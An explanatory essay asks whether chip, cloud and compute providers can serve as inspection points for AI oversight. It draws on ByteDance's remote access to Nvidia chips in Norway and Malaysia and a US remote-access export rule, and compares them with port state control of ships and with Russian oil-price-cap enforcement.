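# Can chip, cloud and compute providers serve as inspection points for the oversight of AI?

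## What an inspectable chokepoint is, and which companies AI depends on

Developers train and run the largest AI systems in data centres that each hold thousands of specialised processors. The computing power that these AI chips supply is usually called compute. Relatively few companies design the chips, make them, house them and rent them out. Researchers and some governments have therefore asked whether those companies could serve as inspection points, where an authority examines AI work and stops it if necessary, much as port authorities inspect foreign ships. A chokepoint here means a place in a supply chain that most users must pass through and few parties control. It is an inspectable chokepoint if an authority can also lawfully look there, learn something relevant and stop what passes through.

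A single AI computing contract can involve companies from several countries. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract under which Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, rents computing power from Nscale, a British firm, at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The machines contain 2,304 B200 chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia has no factories for making such chips, and *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) identifies the Taiwanese company TSMC as the manufacturer. Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to the Financial Times. ByteDance could not buy these chips in China because US export controls bar their shipment there.

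The newspaper reported that the arrangement was legal. ByteDance used chips in someone else's data centre over a network and never received the chips. Export lawyers call this remote access.

Several governments have some claim to inspect this work. The data centre is in Norway, the company that runs the machines is based in Britain, the company that signed the contract is based in Singapore, and that company's reported owner is based in China. US export law also applies to the chips wherever they go. The public record would not have helped any of these governments much. Nscale's prospectus for its New York listing does not name its largest customer, Spring, which brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. An exhibit about a $105 million loan names Spring, but neither document mentions ByteDance. According to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000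 Nvidia B200 chips*, a supporting document describes Spring only as a significant customer.

BIS (2026), the export bureau of the US Commerce Department, has since issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The Glomfjord contract covers three times as many chips, and more powerful ones. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. ByteDance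 uses Nscale sites in Norway and Iceland, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*.

The United States now claims some authority over what a British company does in a Norwegian building, based on the origin of the chip. It can use that authority only if someone knows who the customer is.

### From the chip designer to the API gateway

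A second ByteDance deal, in Malaysia, shows more of the links between chip designer and user. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, was to supply 500 racks of 72 chips each. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the racks, and ByteDance would use them for research and development.

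Nvidia is at the start of this chain and knows something about the middle. It told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before that partner receives products, whether directly or through a server maker. These checks can reveal commercial oddities, such as Aolani's plan for a cluster worth around $2.5 billion when it operated about $100 million worth of hardware and it was not clear who was paying. Nvidia said it had no objection to the deal. But a chip designer can know its cloud partner, and even the partner's main tenant, without knowing what the tenant computes.

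The chip factory is even further from the user. TSMC knows which company ordered a chip and what the design can do, which is useful if the worry is a designer with a hidden owner. The November rule relies on this knowledge. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), when a designer lacks approved status, chip factories and the firms that package and test chips must presume that the designer's advanced chips fall under export control, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut the presumption. But the factory has no ordinary way to learn who will train a model on those chips two years later. A server maker such as Aivres knows what it built, who paid and where it delivered the racks, but it too knows little about what happens after delivery.

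Some compute providers own the buildings that house their machines. Others use colocation, where a landlord rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings and runs its own machines. Nscale (2026) says that it uses both kinds of site, so the company that owns the chips may not own the building. A colocation landlord knows its tenant, can see how much electricity the tenant uses, and is very likely to notice a large AI installation. But it may not know its tenant's customers, who are the ones that matter in a case like Glomfjord.

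A compute provider supplies AI computing power to others. Because it rents out its machines rather than selling them, it keeps the practical ability to end the service. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani stresses that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The provider also deals directly with the user, so it is the natural place for a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Airlines and banks have had comparable duties for years. The check has to cover the owner as well as the name on the contract. At Glomfjord that name is Spring, and a check that stopped there would have found a Singapore company.

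The November rule pushes this work down the chain through hardware suppliers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have their headquarters or owners in China or another listed country. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, that is a warning sign for the supplier.

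An inspector who knows who the customer is must still find out what work the customer is running. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main kinds of AI work as phases in the life of a model. In training, the model learns from a vast body of data. A large training run can occupy thousands of linked chips, and engineers measure its size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. In inference, the trained model answers requests, and a company can run many copies of it at once.

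Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already hold billing records and basic data on how their hardware is used, and could probably use these to tell a large training run from inference and estimate the compute it consumed. Providers would still need to develop the techniques for this, and the paper lists robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems. The authors state more firmly that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test on it.

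The type of service also matters. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Nscale rents out bare machines with no preinstalled software and sells a ready-made inference service. The customer controls nearly everything that runs on a bare machine, while the provider operates the software that handles each request to the inference service.

This difference already matters in law. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to pick the next product or video to show. Recommending videos is a large part of what TikTok does. Applying the exemption to ByteDance therefore requires finding out what its rented chips are computing, which an invoice does not show.

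The last link is the API gateway, the online interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's machines. The company that runs it can see the account, the request and the model's answer, so it knows more about use than companies further up the chain. The gateway gives it no information about models that others train. Anyone with suitable machines can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, without going through a gateway. Heim and colleagues exclude ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider. This distinction is sensible because a compute provider sees machines at work rather than conversations.

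One company often owns several links in the AI supply chain. Meta and ByteDance run data centres for their own use, and Google both develops models and rents out machines. A know-your-customer check has little meaning when the customer is another department of the same company. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover in-house computing too, because otherwise a developer could escape the rules by classing its work as internal. That would close the legal gap, but there would still be no outside party with an independent view of the work, which was much of the appeal of using compute providers for oversight.

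### What makes a good inspection point

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware suits oversight better than data or algorithms do, for four reasons. Large installations are detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Hardware is excludable, because it is far easier to withhold a physical chip from someone than a published algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These points hold for hardware in general, but an inspector has to deal with a particular company under a particular law, and five tests are useful for that.

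1. Users cannot easily avoid the point. A developer that loses one cloud contract can look for another, and ByteDance has had dealings with providers in at least three countries. Replacing the leading chip designer is harder, though Huawei's chips offer Chinese developers a partial way round.
2. Few parties control it. An authority can build a working relationship with a handful of firms. With hundreds, it depends on spot checks and on the honesty of the rest.
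3. A government has power over it, through the company, the building or the goods. The four properties leave this one out, and at Glomfjord it is the most tangled of the five.
4. Inspection there reveals something relevant. What counts as relevant depends on what the authority wants to know, which is where many arguments about compute go wrong.
5. The authority can refuse passage, and early enough to matter. A factory can decline an order and a provider can close an account. A designer that has already sold a chip has, as a rule, no hold over it.

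No link in the chain easily passes all five tests. The factory and the designer are hard to avoid and have few competitors, but inspecting them reveals little. Compute providers and gateways see much more, but there are more of them to choose from.

### Watching a hub and cutting users off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman worked out a related problem for banking and the internet. Global networks, they observe, tend to grow hubs through which most traffic passes, and a state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, name these the panopticon effect, which is the gathering of information from what passes through, and the chokepoint effect, which is cutting an adversary off. (Their second term is narrower than the everyday word chokepoint, which covers the place itself.)

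To obtain information from a hub or use it to exclude others, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. Farrell and Newman's two cases differ in this respect. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could require the hub both to hand over information and to exclude other countries, as long as they agreed among themselves. In internet communications, the United States could obtain information on its own, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from the network.

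For some years, AI computing looked like the reverse of the internet case. The United States could stop advanced chips from going to China, but it largely could not see what foreign data centres did with such chips, and by its own account its rules did not cover that use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so exports nothing. The November rule is meant to add some monitoring to the existing power to block chips.

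Ereli goes further and regards compute as almost a textbook case of both effects, since every model and every query passes through a few companies. This seems too quick, because the two effects depend on different companies. Nvidia and TSMC can refuse to supply chips but don't see queries. The company that runs the gateway does see them, but a customer it turns away may well find another supplier or an open-weight model. In banking, one messaging hub could both monitor traffic and cut off users. An AI inspection scheme would probably have to coordinate several companies in several countries to get the same result.

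### Three aims that need different evidence

Proposals to use compute providers for oversight serve at least three purposes, and people often argue for one with evidence that belongs to another.

One purpose is to deny chips to a rival state. For this, the authority needs to know where the chips are, who uses them and who owns the user, but what the user computes hardly matters. The November rule mostly serves this purpose. It depends on where the user is headquartered and how many chips are involved, so a Norwegian developer could rent the same 2,304 chips at Glomfjord without coming near the rule's threshold.

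Another aim is to know who is training large models, whether they are domestic or foreign. The authority then needs to recognise when training happens and add up the compute it uses. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, partly served this aim by providing for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports when they trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending such records to domestic customers above a high compute threshold. Even a complete register of this kind would miss some models worth knowing about, since Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models can be dangerous even if they use little compute.

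The last, and the most demanding for an inspector, is to check that a developer follows safety rules. A provider could know its customer's owners and the exact FLOP count of a training run and still not know whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities or acted on the results. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator during processing, will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, but they present this as a matter for further research. For now, a compute provider can help more narrowly, by confirming that a run took place and how large it was, and by withdrawing the machines if a regulator finds a breach through other evidence.

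Success at one of these aims therefore proves little about the others. When customs officers intercept smuggled chips, they show that border checks can work against smuggling, but not that anyone can audit a safety test. Failure at one aim doesn't imply failure at the others either. ByteDance's presence in Norway is a setback for a policy of denying it chips, yet a regulator who wanted to know what large developers are training might prefer to have them there, where courts and inspectors can reach the building. The aims can also conflict. If Nscale gets no licence and ByteDance takes its work home to China, Washington will have denied it those chips, but no Western government will be able to inspect what it trains there.

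## The record of port inspections of foreign ships

European governments have inspected foreign ships in their ports under coordinated rules since 1982, and most other maritime regions have since copied them. This practice, called port state control, is the closest working example of what people propose for compute providers, and it has produced decades of statistics. A ship's flag state is the country where it is registered and whose law governs it at sea, while the port state is the foreign country whose port it has entered. Paris MoU (2026), the body through which European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections, describes port state control as a way to enforce international rules where a ship's owner and flag state have failed to do so.

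### How inspection moved from the flag to the port

On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires this flag state to ensure that its ships are seaworthy and properly crewed. Owners can choose their flag, and many countries run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships in return for fees. Critics call these flags of convenience. A register that strictly enforces the rules raises costs for shipowners, who can move their ships to a laxer one.

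The flag state may also rarely see its ships. Mongolia, for example, is landlocked. Port officials in the Asia-Pacific inspected Mongolian-flagged ships 73 times in 2025 and found faults in all but one of the inspections, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Most flag states leave technical surveys to private classification societies, known in this role as recognised organisations. The shipowner usually picks and pays the society, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

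The first coordinated attempt to deal with this came in 1978, when eight North Sea states signed a memorandum in The Hague (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*). It mainly concerned living and working conditions on board. That same month the Amoco Cadiz, an American-owned tanker sailing under the Liberian flag, lost its steering off Brittany and ran aground. It spilled roughly 220,000 tonnes of crude oil, which washed up on French beaches.

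The tanker was on its way to Rotterdam and was not due to stop in France, so a French inspector would have had no reason to board it. The countries whose ports such ships used had to work together to inspect them. After the spill, European governments widened their plans to cover safety and pollution, and in 1982 fourteen countries agreed to coordinate inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. The memorandum now has 27 active members, and there are nine such regional agreements worldwide. The US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

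### The legal basis

A country has full sovereignty over its ports because they lie in its internal waters. A foreign ship that enters voluntarily comes under local authority, and the port state may set conditions for entry. A ship that only sails past has a right of innocent passage through coastal waters, and the coastal state has much less power over its construction, equipment and crew. A ship that enters port in distress is a special case because its entry is not voluntary.

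A port state may inspect foreign ships because it is sovereign over its ports, but treaties set the standards and limit what inspectors may do. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, inspectors must accept a valid certificate unless they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match it. If the mismatch is serious, the port state must detain the ship until it can sail safely. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar clause. Both treaties also require inspectors to avoid undue delay, and entitle a ship to compensation if it is held without good reason.

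Treaties normally bind only the countries that join them, so an owner could have avoided a treaty's standards by registering a ship in a country that had not joined. SOLAS and MARPOL therefore require member states to treat ships of non-parties no more favourably than they treat each other's. The non-party has still accepted no obligation, but its ships must meet the standard to use member states' ports. Port states can thus extend a standard well beyond the governments that agreed to it, as long as they control ports that shipowners need.

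### An inspection from arrival to release

Inspectors choose most ships before they see them. In the Paris system, a shared database assigns each ship a risk profile. Mejia and colleagues list the criteria that have applied since 2011: the ship's type, age, flag and recognised organisation, the operating company's record, and the number of deficiencies and detentions in the previous 36 months. The profile determines how often a ship is due for inspection. The interval is five to six months for high-risk ships, ten to twelve months for standard-risk ships, and two to three years for low-risk ships.

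The flag's contribution to this profile comes from a formula, which Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) sets out. Take a flag whose ships had *N* inspections in three years. If inspectors detained ships at an acceptable rate *p*, set at 7%, there would be about *N·p* detentions. The formula then adds a margin for chance:

limit = *N·p* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N·p*·(1 − *p*))

A flag with more detentions than this goes on a black list. Subtracting the 0.5 and the margin from *N·p* gives a lower limit, and flags below it go on a white list. The rest go on a grey list. With the factor 1.645, a flag with a true detention rate of 7% would land on the black list only about one time in twenty. Cameroon had 138 inspections, which gave it an upper limit of 15 detentions, and its 44 detentions put it on the black list. Panama had 338 detentions but was on the white list, because its 5,731 inspections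 gave it a lower limit of 369.

A ship can get a low-risk profile only if its flag is white-listed and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Owners who choose a good flag therefore face fewer inspections.

Once on board, the inspector reads the certificates and walks round the bridge, the decks and the engine room. If the papers are in order and the ship looks sound, the inspection can end there. An expired certificate, heavy corrosion or a crew that cannot carry out a fire drill gives clear grounds for a closer examination, and the inspector can then have equipment tested. High-risk ships get a fuller examination from the start.

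Most faults do not keep a ship in port. In the Paris region, inspectors found deficiencies in 60% of inspections in 2025 but detained only about one ship in twenty-four. They detain ships that would endanger people or the sea if they sailed, and set a repair deadline for lesser faults. Detention is expensive for the owner. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* puts the average loss at 5.6 days per detention in 2025, though RightShip sells ship-vetting services and has an interest in emphasizing the risk.

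To get the ship released, the owner repairs the faults and the inspector checks the repairs. Asia-Pacific authorities did 11% of their 12,607 follow-up inspections remotely in 2025. If the port has no suitable repair facilities, the inspector can let the ship sail to a named repair yard.

Ships that repeatedly fail inspections can be banned from every port in the region. The Paris MoU imposed 45 such bans between 2023 and 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, eleven because the ship did not turn up at the repair yard, and one because it left port while under detention. Detained ships hardly ever escape, since those last twelve cases compare with about 2,000 detentions over the same three years.

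### What the annual figures can and cannot show

The Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions (4.18%) and 19 bans. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019. The organisation regards the increase as a possible sign of falling standards, although it found no particular type of fault behind it. In the Asia-Pacific region, the Tokyo MOU counted 35,546 inspections, the most in its history, and 1,255 detentions (3.53%, down from 4.32% two years earlier). Inspectors boarded about two thirds of the 30,046 ships that visited the region.

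The rate goes up when ships get worse, but also when inspectors become stricter or better at picking bad ships, so ships are not necessarily getting worse in Europe and better in Asia. The number of recorded deficiencies also depends on what inspectors look for. In autumn 2025 the two organisations ran a joint campaign on the systems that treat ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species. Recorded ballast-water deficiencies tripled in the Asia-Pacific region and rose from 965 to 1,591 in the Paris region. Ships' equipment is very unlikely to have deteriorated that quickly, so most of the rise must have come from inspectors paying more attention to it.

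A more basic difficulty is selection bias. Inspectors pick ships because they expect to find something wrong, so the detention rate applies only to the ships they picked. Singapore inspected 3% of the 16,548 ships that called there, and nearly nine in ten of its inspections were of high-risk ships. Its detention rate of 8.52% was the highest in the region, but it is very weak evidence about the average ship in Singapore.

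The same bias makes it hard to measure whether inspections work. Inspected ships tend to be worse to begin with, so they may have more accidents than uninspected ships even if every inspection does some good. Governments could get a less biased answer by inspecting some ships at random and following them afterwards. The main studies have instead used records of ordinary inspections.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

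The best-known result is a 63% drop in reported deficiencies from one inspection of a ship to the next. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) found this in 874 repeated inspections. The study used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. It also fitted Poisson models, which suit counts such as the number of deficiencies, and found that a ship's age, type and flag were significant predictors.

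This is good evidence that inspections get ships repaired, but the true effect is probably smaller than it appears. A ship in an unusually bad state at one inspection will tend to look better at the next, whatever the inspector did (regression to the mean). Separating this from the effect of inspection would require a comparison with similar ships that nobody had inspected, and inspection records contain no deficiency counts for such ships. Owners may also learn what inspectors check and fix that first.

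Mejia and colleagues later examined 42,071 inspections by 18 countries around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009, and found that the same kinds of fault often came back. In the 28,330 cases with an earlier inspection to compare, a ship that had previously had a deficiency in its safety or fire equipment was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one again, though the figure was lower for bulk carriers. Structural faults and poor working conditions persisted to a similar degree. Problems with certificates, which are cheaper to fix than structural faults, persisted much less. The study found no significant link between earlier and later management failings.

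The two results are compatible, because ships can improve on average after an inspection while the bad ones remain worse than the rest. But the second study suggests inspectors are better at getting individual faults fixed than at turning a poor ship into a good one.

Deficiencies are only a stand-in for accidents, which are what governments care about. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined records of 183,819 inspections from several regional systems with accident records from three sources, over six years. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event depends on several factors at once. They could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, a category that covers the loss of a ship, deaths and severe pollution, but not on the probability of serious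 or less serious casualties.

If inspections prevent only one kind of accident, it is best that they prevent very serious ones. But the pattern is hard to interpret. Minor accidents often go unreported, so gaps in the data could hide a real effect on them. The estimate for very serious casualties also depends on how well the model adjusts for inspectors having chosen riskier ships. Mejia and colleagues add that it is difficult to link an accident's cause to an earlier inspection's findings, and that nobody can identify the accidents that inspectors prevented by having faults repaired.

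The news item *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* goes much further and presents it as proven that the regional system helps eliminate substandard ships. Its evidence is that the casualty rate has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate. I would expect both rates to fall as owners replace old ships, with or without inspections.

Newer research is mostly about whether inspectors board the right ships. Authorities choose their targets mainly from past inspection results (Knapp and Heij, 2020, *Improved Strategies for the Maritime Industry to Target Vessels for Inspection*), which is somewhat circular. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, found in 26,515 Indian Ocean inspections that a ship's age was among the main contributors to detention. Knowing this helps inspectors find ships to detain,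 but not necessarily the ships that are likely to sink.

The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reports that more than 70% of the ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. But those were pandemic years, and inspections in the Asia-Pacific region fell from 31,372 in 2019 to 19,416 in 2020. The figure also means little without the share of all ships that went uninspected. A more useful follow-up study, based on five years of data, suggests that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss, partly by being based on which ships have serious incidents instead of which ones get detained.

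### Lenient ports, new flags and false flags

Inspection results differ widely even among countries that sign the same memorandum, train their inspectors together and share a manual. The following figures for 2025 come from the Tokyo MOU, with the share of high-risk ships calculated from its counts.

| Port state | Inspections | Share of high-risk ships | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
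| Singapore | 528 | 88% | 45 | 8.52% |
| China | 9,894 | 49% | 689 | 6.96% |
| Australia | 2,769 | 24% | 133 | 4.80% |
| Japan | 4,014 | 42% | 101 | 2.52% |
| Indonesia | 3,736 | 36% | 37 | 0.99% |
| Viet Nam | 3,076 | 44% | 3 | 0.10% |

Selection explains Singapore's position fairly well, but not Viet Nam's. Vietnamese inspectors boarded nearly as large a share of high-risk ships as Chinese inspectors, and almost twice as large a share as Australian inspectors, yet Australia's detention rate was almost fifty times Viet Nam's. High risk is a broad category and the ships on each route differ, but a gap this large very likely means that inspectors differ on what justifies detention. For the United States, which is outside the regional agreements, the Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 77 detentions from 8,999 safety examinations, a rate of 0.85%.

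Owners can exploit such differences. A company with one poor ship can use it on routes between lenient ports and send its better ships to Australia. It can also change the ship's flag or classification society, which researchers call flag-hopping and class-hopping. Some societies are much less reliable than others. Between 2023 and 2025, 26 of the 18,350 Paris MoU inspections involving DNV, a large society based in Norway, led to detentions over faults for which it was responsible. For the small organisations that the statistics list only as "other", 35 of 342 inspections led to such detentions.

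A ship that changes its name and flag still keeps its record, because its IMO number stays with it for life. Moving to an unreliable flag or classification society also worsens its risk profile.

The large flags of convenience now do reasonably well on this measure. The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama are all on the Paris white list, with three-year detention rates of about 3%, 4% and 6%, compared with around 30% for Tanzania and Cameroon. One plausible reason is that big registers would lose customers if blacklisting led to extra inspections of their ships. The lists alone cannot establish this, but they show that "flag of convenience" is a poor guide to a ship's condition.

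Some ships sail under false flags, claiming a registration that does not exist or that the named country never granted. In May 2025 the IMO announced that Sint Maarten, a Caribbean territory, has no international ship register. Asia-Pacific inspectors boarded ships claiming its flag 32 times that year and detained four. They also found ships with fraudulent registrations from Aruba and Malawi. A false flag leaves no government responsible for the ship and makes flag statistics meaningless, but inspectors can still board the ship once it is in port.

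Ships can avoid a port state's inspections by not calling at its ports. The Paris MoU warns of ships that operate outside legitimate oversight and pass along its members' coasts without stopping. The best-known examples are oil tankers that trade without Western insurance.

### The conditions behind the system

Port inspection depends first on the ship being in port. The inspector can open a fire door or ask the crew to start a pump, and the owner cannot load or unload without exposing the ship to inspection. A data centre is also a physical place, and the country where it stands may have powers to enter it. But a customer whose computing work runs there may have no staff, property or office in that country, and can move the work to another country over a network.

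Port inspection also depends on ships coming back. Deadlines, inspection histories and bans only have force because most ships trade in the same region for years. Regional cooperation strengthens these measures, since a ship that avoids Rotterdam and goes to Antwerp will meet inspectors who use the same database. Customers of compute providers often return too, but they have no permanent identifier like a ship's IMO number. The Glomfjord contract was in Spring's name, and ByteDance's next contract could be in another company's.

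A port that detains a ship holds valuable property that earns its owner nothing while idle, so the owner has a strong reason to make repairs quickly. A compute provider that suspends a customer mostly withholds its own machines. The suspension can interrupt a training run, perhaps at great expense, but a customer with a copy of its model can continue elsewhere if it finds enough chips.

Finally, inspectors need a standard that the other side accepts. A Chinese inspector who detains a Panamanian ship over its lifeboats is applying rules that Panama has agreed to. Such agreement helps the system work between countries that otherwise distrust each other. China, Japan and Russia are full members of the Tokyo MOU, the US Coast Guard is an observer, and the organisation keeps its database in Moscow. But the Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, and the link between its database and Tokyo's is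 out of use for now. No treaty yet sets comparable technical requirements for AI, so an inspector in a data centre would first need to know what counts as a deficiency.

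## Case histories from insurance, banking, customs and fishing

Most plans for using compute providers as inspection points would have a private company check its own customers. Governments have long asked this of banks, and more recently of insurers. Customs and fisheries officers work for the state and do their own checking, but they start from declarations that shipping companies and fishing vessels send in.

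Case histories can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. If tanker owners managed to replace Western insurance, other industries may be able to replace the companies that check them too. But cases that reach the newspapers are seldom typical. The experiment on shell companies described below is more informative about likelihood, because the researchers chose whom to test instead of relying on cases that had become scandals.

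### Insurers and the price of Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and their allies tried to reduce Russia's oil income without taking its oil off the world market. They banned their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude bound for other countries unless it was sold at or below a set price, at first $60 a barrel. The ban gave them leverage because their companies dominated marine insurance. The twelve insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs (2024) cover about 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims by third parties, such as the victims of an oil spill.

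An insurer does not normally know what a buyer paid for a cargo, so the coalition required companies to pass attestations, signed statements that the oil was within the cap, along the supply chain. *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*, from OFSI, the sanctions office of the British Treasury, groups companies by what they know about the price. Exporters, traders and brokers see the price directly, so they attest to it first, before loading. They also keep an itemised record of freight and other costs, because a seller could hide part of the oil price in an inflated shipping bill. Charterers and trade-finance banks obtain these attestations and pass them on to shipowners and insurers. Each voyage needs a new attestation, and a ship-to-ship transfer of oil starts a new voyage.

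OFSI does not expect to act against a company that has collected the right papers and done appropriate due diligence, even if a counterparty falsified an attestation, though it would pursue the counterparty. Companies that have not taken these steps risk a fine of up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. The American rules contain a similar safe harbour, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC updates its guidance on the price caps on Russian oil* (2024). Such protection is reasonable for companies that cannot see the price, but it rewards them for holding a document even if the document is false.

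The insurers told the UK Parliament in March 2024 that attestation, which starts with a trader's own declaration that they cannot verify, was "a flawed regime". The National's *Boom time for UK insurers of Russian oil shipments despite sanctions* (2024) reports that a representative of NorthStandard, one of the insurers, said every cargo on a ship insured by the group had valid attestations. But a senior EU official had said that almost no Russian oil exported by sea in October 2023 sold for less than $60. Both statements can be true only if Western-insured ships carried almost none of the oil, or if some attestations were false. False attestations are more likely, since the insurers estimated that ships outside their system carried a majority of the oil, not nearly all of it.

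The insurers also had some reason to overlook breaches. Each club is a mutual association that its shipowner and charterer members own or manage, so the customers it checks are also its owners. The group said that nobody had alleged wrongdoing by any of its clubs, and that the clubs end a ship's cover when they find a breach. The clubs paid for the checks themselves, and a commentary in Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, noted that insurers received no compensation for lost revenue or administrative costs.

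The group estimated that around 800 tankers had left its insurers by March 2024 as a direct result of the cap. It was arguing against further duties and had an interest in a high number. But other organisations have since estimated how much oil travels on the shadow fleet, and their figures are also high. The fleet consists of ageing tankers that operate outside Western services, often with owners who are hard to identify.

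Katinas and Raghunandan (2025) of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank, estimated that the shadow fleet carried 62% of Russian crude in October 2025. The other 38% went on tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries. S&P Global, a market data company, put the share carried by such Western-linked tankers at only 27.5% that month, so the estimates have a margin of error of at least ten percentage points. CREA's *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025) reported that the shadow fleet's share rose to 72% in November.

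The most recent figures also include refined products. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, reports that shadow tankers carried 63% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from the Ukrainian research group KSE Institute, puts their share at two thirds, or 3.6 of 5.4 million barrels a day. Counts of the ships differ much more because they cover different trades. KSE Institute counted 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in October, while the tracking platform MarineTraffic counted 2,793 shadow vessels worldwide in April, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Shadow fleet contracts in April, but oil flows remain high*.

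Some of this movement is compliance rather than evasion, because a law-abiding owner has to leave when the oil price rises above the cap. Lin (2026), in *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*, reported for S&P Global that Western-linked tankers withdrew when Russian crude rose above the cap in March 2026, and their share of crude exports fell to 20.3%. Lin (2026) later reported that their share reached its highest level in a year in July, after the price had fallen below the cap early that month. But Russia had other ships ready, so the cap mostly governed oil that would have sold below it anyway.

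Its effect on Russian income is harder to determine. Russia still exported 6% more crude in the fourth year of the war than before the invasion, but earned less from oil because it had to offer discounts, according to a CREA study covered in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The cap was only one of several sanctions that could have caused this loss. By October 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had driven up oil prices, Russia's income from seaborne crude was the highest in CREA's data, which begin in January 2022. The EU's cap was then $44 a barrel, and Interfax-Ukraine's *EU freezes Russian oil price cap adjustment for a year* reports that the EU has suspended the cap's automatic adjustment until July 2027.

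Governments have also pressured the countries that register these ships, with mixed results. After the EU sanctioned the company that handled registrations for the Comoros and Gambia, both countries registered fewer tankers, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers*. Wickenden found that the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 112 to 40 in a year. Sanctions made small registries more cautious, but they also moved many tankers to the flag of Russia, which has a strong interest in protecting the trade. Russian-flagged ships now carry 47% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil, up from 6%.

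The countries that host a chokepoint may not want to use it either. In April 2026 the EU indefinitely postponed a complete ban on shipping services for Russian crude after Greece and Malta objected, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil* (2026). The two countries argued that a ban would only push more oil onto shadow tankers. The record since 2022 partly supports that argument, but both countries also have shipping companies that profit from the trade.

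### Banks and anonymous companies

Banks in most countries must run KYC checks on their customers and on the people who ultimately own or control them, known as beneficial owners. They must also report suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force sets the international standards, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Governments are also supposed to be able to find out who owns a company. In practice this often depends on corporate service providers, businesses that set up companies for clients. If one of these businesses never records the owner, a bank that later checks the company has much less information to work with, and so would a compute provider.

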